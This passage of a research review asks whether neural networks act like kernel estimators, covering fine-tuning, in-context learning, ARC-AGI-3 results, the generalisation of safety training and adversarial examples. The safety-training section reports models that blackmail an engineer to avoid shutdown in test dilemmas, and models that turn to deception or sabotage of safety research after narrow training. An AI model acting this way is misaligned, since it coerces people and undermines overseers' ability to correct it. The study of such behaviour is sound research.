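In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether this sum behaves like a machine with a fixed kernel. They used RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. For each task they computed the pretrained model's tangent kernel, fitted a kernel machine with it, and compared that machine with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on four of the tasks.

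| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles | 84.2% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance fairly consistently on 12 of the 14 tasks. That alone does not show that fine-tuning is in the kernel regime, because a good kernel can perform as well as a network that learned in a different way. So Malladi and colleagues also checked that the model changed almost linearly with its parameters and that the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight tasks passed consistently. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and made them generous. For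 example, a linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt's wording. For a film review, the researchers added a phrase such as "It was" and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible". Without such a phrase, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was otherwise only 3 points. When the task was to classify questions by type, where the kernel did badly, the added prompt was just a colon. In two of the sentence-pair tasks, the label word "Maybe" made the text ungrammatical.

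Malladi and colleagues' theorem suggests a reason. If the prompt turns the task into one that a very wide pretrained model can already do, fine-tuning has little to correct, so the parameters barely move and the kernel stays fixed. An awkward prompt makes the parameters move more. This kernel account of sensitivity to wording concerns how the model learns, not where it fails afterwards. The researchers tested on new examples of the same tasks and did not measure whether errors increased with gradient distance.

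The kernel description fits best where the fine-tuning examples matter least. On film reviews, the pretrained model was already far better than chance, so much of the final prediction comes from the pretrained model's contribution, b(x). Any brittleness in b(x) comes from pretraining, which the fitted kernel does not describe.

### Examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that, as the number of examples grows, Bayesian inference from such a prompt approaches a Nadaraya-Watson estimator whose training points are those examples. They also reported that attention and internal features in real language models match this behaviour.

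Attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier in the text, has the same form as a kernel estimator. The model computes a vector q for the current position and vectors k_i and v_i for each earlier one, then outputs the average of the v_i with weights proportional to exp(q · k_i). If all the k_i have the same length, these weights are exactly those of a Gaussian kernel with σ = √2, because q · k_i then equals −‖q − k_i‖²/2 plus a term that is the same for every i and cancels when the weights are normalized. Models usually scale the dot product down first, which increases the bandwidth.

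Nadaraya-Watson predictions stay within the range of the labels, so a model that only made such predictions could not continue the sequence 2, 4, 6 with 8. Real models stack many attention steps with other layers between them, and Akyürek and co-workers showed in 2022 that transformers can perform a form of linear regression in context, which can predict values outside that range. Min and co-workers found the same year that examples still help when their labels are random. A weighted average of random labels would be useless, so part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps from the examples showing what kind of text and answer to expect.

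*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with a Gaussian process, the probabilistic form of kernel regression. With enough examples in the prompt, the models often approached its accuracy. Larger models learned faster, and all of them learned smooth functions more easily, as the minimax rates for kernel estimators suggest. But almost any reasonable learning method does better on smooth functions, and similar accuracy does not show that the models compute the same thing as a Gaussian process.

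A fixed kernel can also learn in context. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), each training example is a list of pairs (x_i, y_i) followed by a new x, and the label is the correct y for that x. Each list follows one linear rule, y = β · x, drawn from a limited pool. The learner is kernel regression with a rotation-invariant kernel that compares entire lists.

This might work even for a rule that never occurred in training. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the average of y_i x_i over a long list of L pairs is close to β, so (1/L) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x) is a good prediction. This is a polynomial of degree three in the numbers on the list, and rotation-invariant kernels can learn low-degree polynomials given enough data. The same polynomial works for every β, so a kernel that has learned it can handle a new rule without learning a new computation.

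### Reformatted prompts and altered puzzles

The older evidence that language models depend on familiar wording is strong. In 2023 Sclar and co-workers changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and co-workers varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, and accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered performance by up to 65%.

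These results fit the kernel explanation less well than they seem to. Sclar and co-workers found that how well a format worked with one model was only weakly related to how well it worked with another. If models learned from much the same web text, the same formats should be far from that text for all of them, so this distance cannot be the main reason for the differences. The errors caused by the added clause in the maths problems look more like those caused by the shortcuts described earlier. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the calculation, so a model that has learned to use them all will go wrong when one is irrelevant.

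The role of familiarity is clearer in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Lawsen pointed out in a reply that some of the largest river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that the answers to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles exceeded the models' output limits. Neither objection affects the comparison between the 31-move and 11-move puzzles. But these puzzles differ in more than familiarity, because a short rule generates every move in Tower of Hanoi, while river crossing requires search.

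When researchers train a model from scratch, they know what it has seen. Zhao and co-workers did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), with small models that learned to transform strings of letters step by step. The models did well on transformations like those in training but failed when the transformations, the length of the strings or the format changed. A little training on the new kind of problem restored much of their performance. An obvious objection is that such small models, trained on so narrow a set of tasks, had little opportunity to learn anything general. The experiment shows that writing out the reasoning does not by itself end a network's dependence on its training data, but it leaves open how far broad training can reduce that dependence.

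Language models were still sensitive to format in 2026, in that their scores could depend on the harness, the software that passes a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% in one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. Researchers had built the harness with knowledge of only three of the games, and it did not reliably help in others.

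### Games without instructions

These games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a test that the foundation designed to measure how well a system copes with something new. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score for each completed level depends on the number of actions a, compared with a human baseline h:

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline to complete a level would get 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first contributes a fifteenth of the score. Across such games, a model that matched the human baseline on every first level and solved nothing else would score 6.7%.

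In March the best model scored 0.50%. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September results are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November results are from Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and his later review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize.

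| Month (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points on the same games, so memory, rather than the unfamiliarity of the games, accounted for most of the points it lost in the standard set-up.

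GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules quickly. In the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes on each game in a compact algebra of its own, recording the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the next moves. ARC Prize had expected that models might solve the games but need far more exploration than people, and it reports that this did not happen.

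### Whether the games were far from the training data

The foundation kept the scored games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones. It also required every game to differ from the others and from existing video games. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined.

This test is lenient, because two games could share most of their mechanics and still pass. If the shortest solution to each game is 200 lines, a program that solves both needs at least 200 lines, so the pair fails only if solving the second game requires no additional lines. The foundation's designers did more than this to keep the games distinct, but the program test alone does not ensure that they differ greatly.

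Developers can also make the training data more like a test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this probably happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which used static puzzles. A model invents similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the correct ones. Millions of these puzzles cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that the model needs to adapt little to solve a new one. As evidence, the paper cites a passage in which Gemini 3 called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. This matches the colour code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

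Something similar may have contributed to the rise between March and November. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, using a modified open model on a single graphics card. The agent learned each game only through its prompt and its files, where it recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses. No weights were trained on the test games. However, one selected entry switched after six hours to weights from reinforcement learning, and the system was set up to collect its past games for such training.

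Zeng and colleagues used a harness to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. The harness makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the harness reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. But neither the games nor the training data changed, so the distance between them cannot explain the low score without the harness.

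A defender of the kernel explanation can answer that the harness changed the queries. With the harness, the model writes and corrects short programs instead of naming the best move in an unfamiliar game, and its training data contain a huge number of short programs. Each step may then be close to the training data even though the whole task is not.

### Proofs of open theorems

The same reply can be made about mathematics. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the announcement of a proof made via Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

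Many books and papers state the Riemann hypothesis, so a prompt that states it is close to the training data by word overlap or embedding distance, but the training data did not contain the answer. A kernel estimator that compared the prompt with these passages and combined the text that followed them would produce another account of an unsolved problem. The prompt's distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to how hard the task is, and any useful kernel description has to apply to the steps of the proof.

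Even when every step is familiar, a model can fail at a long problem because errors accumulate. If each of 1,000 steps is correct with probability 0.99 and nothing catches the errors, the whole chain is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. With probability 0.999, it is correct 37% of the time. A proof checker improves these odds by exposing mistakes so that the model can try again, and the next frame of a game does the same for a wrong guess about the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that the reasoning of the models of March worked where they knew enough about a field and their answers could be checked exactly. The foundation took this as a sign that the models were still limited by their training.

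That restriction looks weaker after the results of September and November, but the games and the proofs both come with reliable feedback. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. The review is one person's summary of early reactions, not a measurement. Still, ordinary requests are surely more common in the training data than open problems in mathematics, so an explanation based on distance from that data would predict that the model handles ordinary requests better.

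The kernel explanation could fit all this if we counted a step as close to the training data whenever the model got it right, but then it would predict nothing. It needs a measure of closeness that researchers can calculate before seeing the result. Gradient similarity would qualify, and researchers could test it by comparing its values for steps a model got wrong with those for equally difficult steps it got right.

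### How training for good conduct carries over

Developers also train models to behave well, but this training cannot cover every situation a model will face. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well such training generalizes to situations it did not cover. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

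They attribute the misconduct of Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in safety training. That training consisted mostly of conversations, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. They suggest that where safety training gave too little guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about rogue AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

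This is close to what the kernel formula implies for fine-tuning. If a query is dissimilar to all the fine-tuning examples, the sum over those examples contributes little and the pretrained output b(x) remains. Kang and colleagues saw image classifiers drift towards a constant answer in much the same way, though a language model's default is a whole pattern of behaviour.

The attempts to close the gap fit the kernel-estimator explanation less well. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the tests. The assistant behaved properly in every training example, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the assistant's values and reasons for acting, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

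Training on only 3 million tokens of quite different data produced the same improvement. The data consisted of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, without using tools or having anything at stake. The resulting model also did better than the others on a separate, broader audit of misconduct. Training on near-copies of the tests had improved the test results without reducing misconduct on held-out audits, so the tests became less useful for detecting problems.

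If surface similarity decided how much an example helps, the near-copies should have worked best. Advice and action might be close under the model's own kernel, but another comparison shows that the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The users' questions were the same in both cases, so the prompts were equally far from the tests and, in kernel terms, only the labels differed.

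Bad behavior can also spread across topics. Researchers at OpenAI cite earlier findings that models trained on a task as narrow as writing insecure code may begin to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. A faulty program and a piece of bad advice have almost no words in common.

Earlier training can affect which of these directions a model takes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing how they were meant to behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Because the alignment examples were the same, their word overlap with any later prompt was also the same. Training on the documents had changed the model before it saw those examples, and presumably changed its kernel too.

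Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer an explanation of such differences that does not involve distance. Networks that do equally well on their training data can compute their answers in different ways and therefore behave differently on other inputs. In a Bayesian theory of learning, a solution with average loss ℓ and complexity λ has a score of about nℓ + λ log n after n examples, and learning favours the solution with the lower score. If the intended behaviour has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, unintended behaviour but a complexity 10 higher, learning favours the unintended behaviour until there are about 9,100 examples. The theory describes an idealised learner, and gradient descent may not arrive at the same solution, but it shows how a model could learn unintended behaviour from correct examples and exhibit it even on prompts close to them.

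## Explanations of adversarial examples that do not rest on distance from the data

The main objection to the kernel explanation is that adversarial examples lie very close to images the network classifies correctly. Under the usual limit of 8/255, an attack moves a CIFAR-10 image at most 1.74 in L2 distance, while two random points in the space of possible images are about 22.6 apart. An attack less than 8% as long as that distance can change a conventionally trained network's answer on essentially every photograph.

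### How far apart real classes are

Real photographs could lie much closer together than random points do. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured the gaps between classes, using the same L∞ norm that limits the attacker. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, so any two such images differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some colour value. The smallest gap between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 steps can cover only about a seventh of either gap.

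The gap was also about seven times the usual attack limit on MNIST. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it was three times the limit after Yang and colleagues excluded three duplicate or very noisy images.

These gaps are wide enough that a classifier can resist attacks on the training images simply by copying the label of the nearest training image in the L∞ norm. An attacked training image is at most 8 steps from its original and at least 46 steps from any image of another class, so this rule always labels it correctly. The rule can still mislabel test images, because the nearest training image may belong to the wrong class even before an attack.

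Networks do fail on attacked training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) slightly altered CIFAR-10 training images until a conventionally trained network assigned them to classes the researchers had chosen. Szegedy and colleagues had done much the same with digits. Before the attack, each image was itself a training point, so its distance from the nearest training point was zero.

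Random noise usually leaves the network's answer unchanged, even when it moves the image as far as an attack does. Goodfellow and colleagues tried noise as a defence. They trained a maxout network on digits in which they had randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.25, the full amount their attack allowed, so the noisy digits were as far from the originals as the attacked ones were. The network still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Training on attacked digits instead reduced the error to 17.9%. Extra training points near the originals therefore helped much more when they lay in the directions an attacker would choose.

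### The reply: distance under the learned kernel

A defender of the kernel explanation can reply that distance should be measured by the network's own kernel, under which two images with slightly different pixels might be far apart.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple model in which something like this happens. Two classes form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, and the distance that goes with it is

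√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance measures a step in each direction in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, a step of 0.05 along it covers five standard deviations, though an attacker who measures ordinary length would consider it small.

Their theorem gives the damage when the attacker pays a penalty C on the size of the change. If s_j is the variance of the data in direction j and d is the number of directions, the attack raises the loss by

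Σ_j (C s_j / (C s_j − 1))² − d

For a fixed total variance, this quantity is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 20 and two directions, variances of 1 and 1 give 0.22, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give 3.05, about 14 times as much. The model is vulnerable because the distance measure that suits the data differs from the one that limits the attacker.

A second argument for the reply comes from Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that if the data lie on a surface with few dimensions, training fixes what a classifier does on that surface but leaves its behaviour elsewhere essentially random. With about 20 dimensions of variation among 3,072 pixel values, some 3,050 directions lead off the surface, and the classifier may start giving wrong answers a very short distance along at least one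 of them.

Their example is logistic regression, where the argument holds only under some training methods. Gradient descent from zero never gives weight to a direction in which the data do not vary, so the resulting classifier would ignore a change in that direction. The argument is more plausible for neural networks because they start from random weights. But as Salvatore and colleagues point out, it cannot explain all adversarial examples, because Stutz and co-workers also found some on the data surface.

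Closeness in a network's internal features can also be fragile. Furon (2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, calculates how far a point must move towards a query to rise from the k-th nearest neighbour to the m-th. As a share of its original distance, the typical move is about

1 − (m/k)^(1/ℓ)

where ℓ is the intrinsic dimension around the query. For features that a ResNet-50 computes from CIFAR images, ℓ often exceeds 30. With ℓ = 30, a point can rise from 1,000th to 10th place by moving 14% of the way, whereas with ℓ = 5 it would have to move 60% of the way. This is a real effect of dimension on neighbours, and it favours the kernel explanation. But the calculation measures movement among the features, so it does not show how small a change to the pixels would produce it. A change of rank also matters to a classifier only if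 the neighbours that change places have different labels.

To test the reply, researchers would have to fix the kernel before looking at the errors, for example by taking it from a second network trained separately. They would need to compare attacked images with ordinary test images, which is the missing comparison, and also with images changed randomly by the same amount. The kernel explanation predicts that attacked images lie further from the training points of their own class than the randomly changed images do, and that the network errs about as often on unattacked images as on attacked images at the same distance. The reply would fail if attacked images were no further from those training points than the test images the network gets right.

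Even a successful test would not explain why the kernel magnifies small input changes so much more in some directions than in others. The other explanations of adversarial examples offer reasons.

### Excess linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. They argue that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, because an image with 8 bits per colour value does not record them. But in a nearly linear network with thousands of inputs, these small changes can add up to a large change in the output, as in the single neuron described earlier.

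The clearest case is logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. The worst change for this kind of model depends only on the signs of its weights, so the same pattern, added or subtracted, works for every image. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in this pattern raised the error rate to 99%. The same one-step method made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong answers.

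This account explains why random noise does little harm, and it may also explain why attacks carry over between models. If models trained for the same task learn similar weights, an attack on one should often work on another.

The linear explanation is not literally true, however. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and if the explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding exactly where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. It reports that the two images lie on different pieces, and that the network is significantly less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one.

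The linear account could still hold approximately despite that result, because crossing many pieces matters little if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. A more serious problem, which Salvatore and colleagues also raise, is that attacks taking many small steps do better than one-step attacks. On a linear function, one step in the right direction would already be the best attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training point. Adversarial training also made their maxout network much more robust without changing its type of unit. Nearly linear units therefore make fragile solutions easy to learn, but not inevitable.

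### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks respond to tiny patterns because those patterns actually predict the label. Conventional training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor an ear or a tail over a faint texture that is equally informative.

A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in an image is on average 0.01 above the midpoint between the classes in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Any single value is a weak guide to the class, but the noise in the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.0018, so the side of the midpoint on which the average falls almost always identifies the class. An attack that changes each value by up to 8/255 can shift the average by 0.031, about three times its usual distance from the midpoint,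 and move it to the other side on practically every image.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where the label y is +1 or −1. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. They call a useful feature non-robust if it fails this second condition.

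Their main experiment tests whether such features are enough to learn from. For each training image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until a conventionally trained network assigned it to that class, and then labelled the altered image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks full of wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a group of ImageNet classes.

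| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is more remarkable because the training labels are consistently wrong for what people see in the images. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would call every dog in the test set a cat. The network still got 43.7% of the test images right, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

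A second experiment used an adversarially trained network to build a training set that kept mainly the features this network used. For each original image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When the researchers repeated the procedure using a conventionally trained network to build the set, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. A network's fragility therefore depends partly on which features it can learn from its training data.

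The account can also explain why attacks made for one network fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with fixed targets. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Goh found that visible features leak slightly into the version with random targets, enough to provide a small amount of accuracy. This leak does not explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features lower accuracy. Nakkiran found a larger exception by constructing adversarial examples that do not carry over to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such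 causes can exist alongside the one they proposed.

Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they are less useful than natural features, because a network cannot learn good general representations from them alone. This objection is consistent with the relabelling result, which shows that a conventionally trained classifier does use them.

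### Concentration of measure

Some researchers have argued that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples in high dimensions. Their argument starts from concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that takes up a sizable fraction of the space. If a classifier's errors form such a region, nearly every correctly classified input is close to a misclassified one.

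Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial examples on artificial data. The inputs lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network classifies each point by its sphere. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart.

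"Adversarial Spheres" proves that for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most a constant times Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here n is the dimension, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. With the constant set to 1 and 500 dimensions, the bound is 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.23 at one error in ten million, which is not much more than the 0.18 the attack found. Doubling the bound from its value at 99% would require fewer than two errors in a million.

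A simpler network shows how such rare errors can arise. Its output is Σ α_i z_i² − 1, where the z_i are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and it classifies every point correctly if all 500 of the α_i lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of the α_i were outside that range. On a typical input these mistakes average out, and Gilmer and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. But an attacker can move the input towards a single axis with a wrong α_i, where the other coefficients no longer offset the mistake. When the same network was trained on the full 50 million points, all 500 of the α_i were within the range and it had no adversarial examples, so high dimension made the errors easy to reach but not inevitable.

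A related theorem covers even perfect classifiers. Shafahi and co-workers assumed that the inputs fill the cube of all possible images fairly evenly. If the probability density of a class never exceeds U, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class, then an input from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with probability at least

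1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1. With ε = 1.74, the largest L2 length of a CIFAR-10 attack, the probability would then exceed 99.999%. That would explain the failure of the conventionally trained WideResNet without reference to its training data.

Real images are far from evenly spread. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) drew the tightest box they could around the images of each class, aligned with the main directions in which those images vary. This required more images than dimensions, so they added flipped, cropped and otherwise modified copies. If the volume of the box is e^(−λn), the density U must be at least e^(λn). For 32 × 32 photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80.

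At that density, the bound gives no information until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the distance between two random images. The boxes also shrank faster than the theory allows as resolution rose, with λ reaching 2.91 for seed images of 96 × 96 pixels.

Yang and colleagues prove that robust classifiers exist whenever classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by up to r, it stays within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. The right class is therefore still the nearest, except for a possible tie when the input moves by exactly r. The gaps measured on CIFAR-10 correspond to an r of 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

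Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only a sample of them. The proof therefore shows that robustness is possible on such data without showing how to learn a robust classifier.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Although real images break the assumptions of these theorems, dimension might still matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with 192 networks. They used three collections of large images: vegetable seeds, food, and generated images that a classifier had to match to the generator that made them. They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, which changed the number of input values but kept the content. For each collection and resolution, they trained four network designs, once with each of three kinds of defence and once with none.

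They then looked for the smallest successful attack on each image and recorded the size at which 90% of the attacks succeeded. The table shows this size for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The squared change is an average over all colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Multiplying this average by the number of values and taking the square root gives the L2 length.

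| Pictures | Squared change at 64 pixels, in millionths | Squared change at 400 pixels, in millionths | L2 length at 64 pixels | L2 length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 43 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 316 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated images | 71 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At the higher resolution, much smaller changes to each colour value were enough for the attack. The researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension rises. That depends on the measure, because the total length of the attack increased, though more slowly than the typical distance between two random images. That distance is 6.25 times as large at 400 pixels as at 64, while the attacks on food pictures grew only 2.6-fold.

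The rate of decline also does not match the simple theory, suggested by results on random networks, that an attack of fixed L2 length always suffices. Under that theory, the squared change per value would fall 39-fold over this range. It fell between 6-fold and 23-fold for the most robust networks. For a conventionally trained ResNet-50, it fell 8-fold on food images and 132-fold on generated images. Some of the decline may also come from preparing the images, since the networks built on CLIP showed it too, even though they resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it.

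Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks. They found that making a network choose a particular wrong class took only slightly more change to the image than causing any error, and that the difference shrank as resolution rose. An ordinary image therefore seems to lie close to images that the network would assign to each of the other classes.

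### Class regions that fill image space

For each class, Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they started with random noise and changed it step by step to raise the network's confidence, stopping once it passed 90%.

They measured the region's dimension with the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

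where the λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions, the ratio is 3,072, and if they vary along a single line, it is 1. For the conventionally trained WideResNet, the class regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. The estimate of 20 for natural images comes from a different method, based on the distances to each sample's two nearest neighbours. By that method, the network's regions had at least 500 dimensions.

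The proposed explanation is that a region extending in nearly every direction comes close to every point. In a toy model, Salvatore and colleagues represented the class region as an ellipsoid and calculated its expected squared distance from a random image. This distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The square root of 50 is about 7, four times the size of the largest perturbation allowed in attacks on CIFAR-10, so the toy model reproduces the direction of the effect but not its size.

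If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension. Noise images also had to be changed more to enter the class regions of the robust networks. Even those regions had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 of real photographs. In the few classes where the ratio fell to around 100, some samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer. In most other cases, the samples looked like noise.

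The pattern also appears with larger images and other training methods. A standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet had class regions with more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions. CLIP's regions were as large for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

The sampling method may have produced part of the correlation. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction. If a fragile network needs only a slight change to classify noise as a cat, the resulting samples are still almost the original noise, and their participation ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the rest of the region looks like. A robust network requires a larger change, so its samples keep less of the noise. The measured dimension could therefore partly be a measure of how easily small changes alter the network's output.

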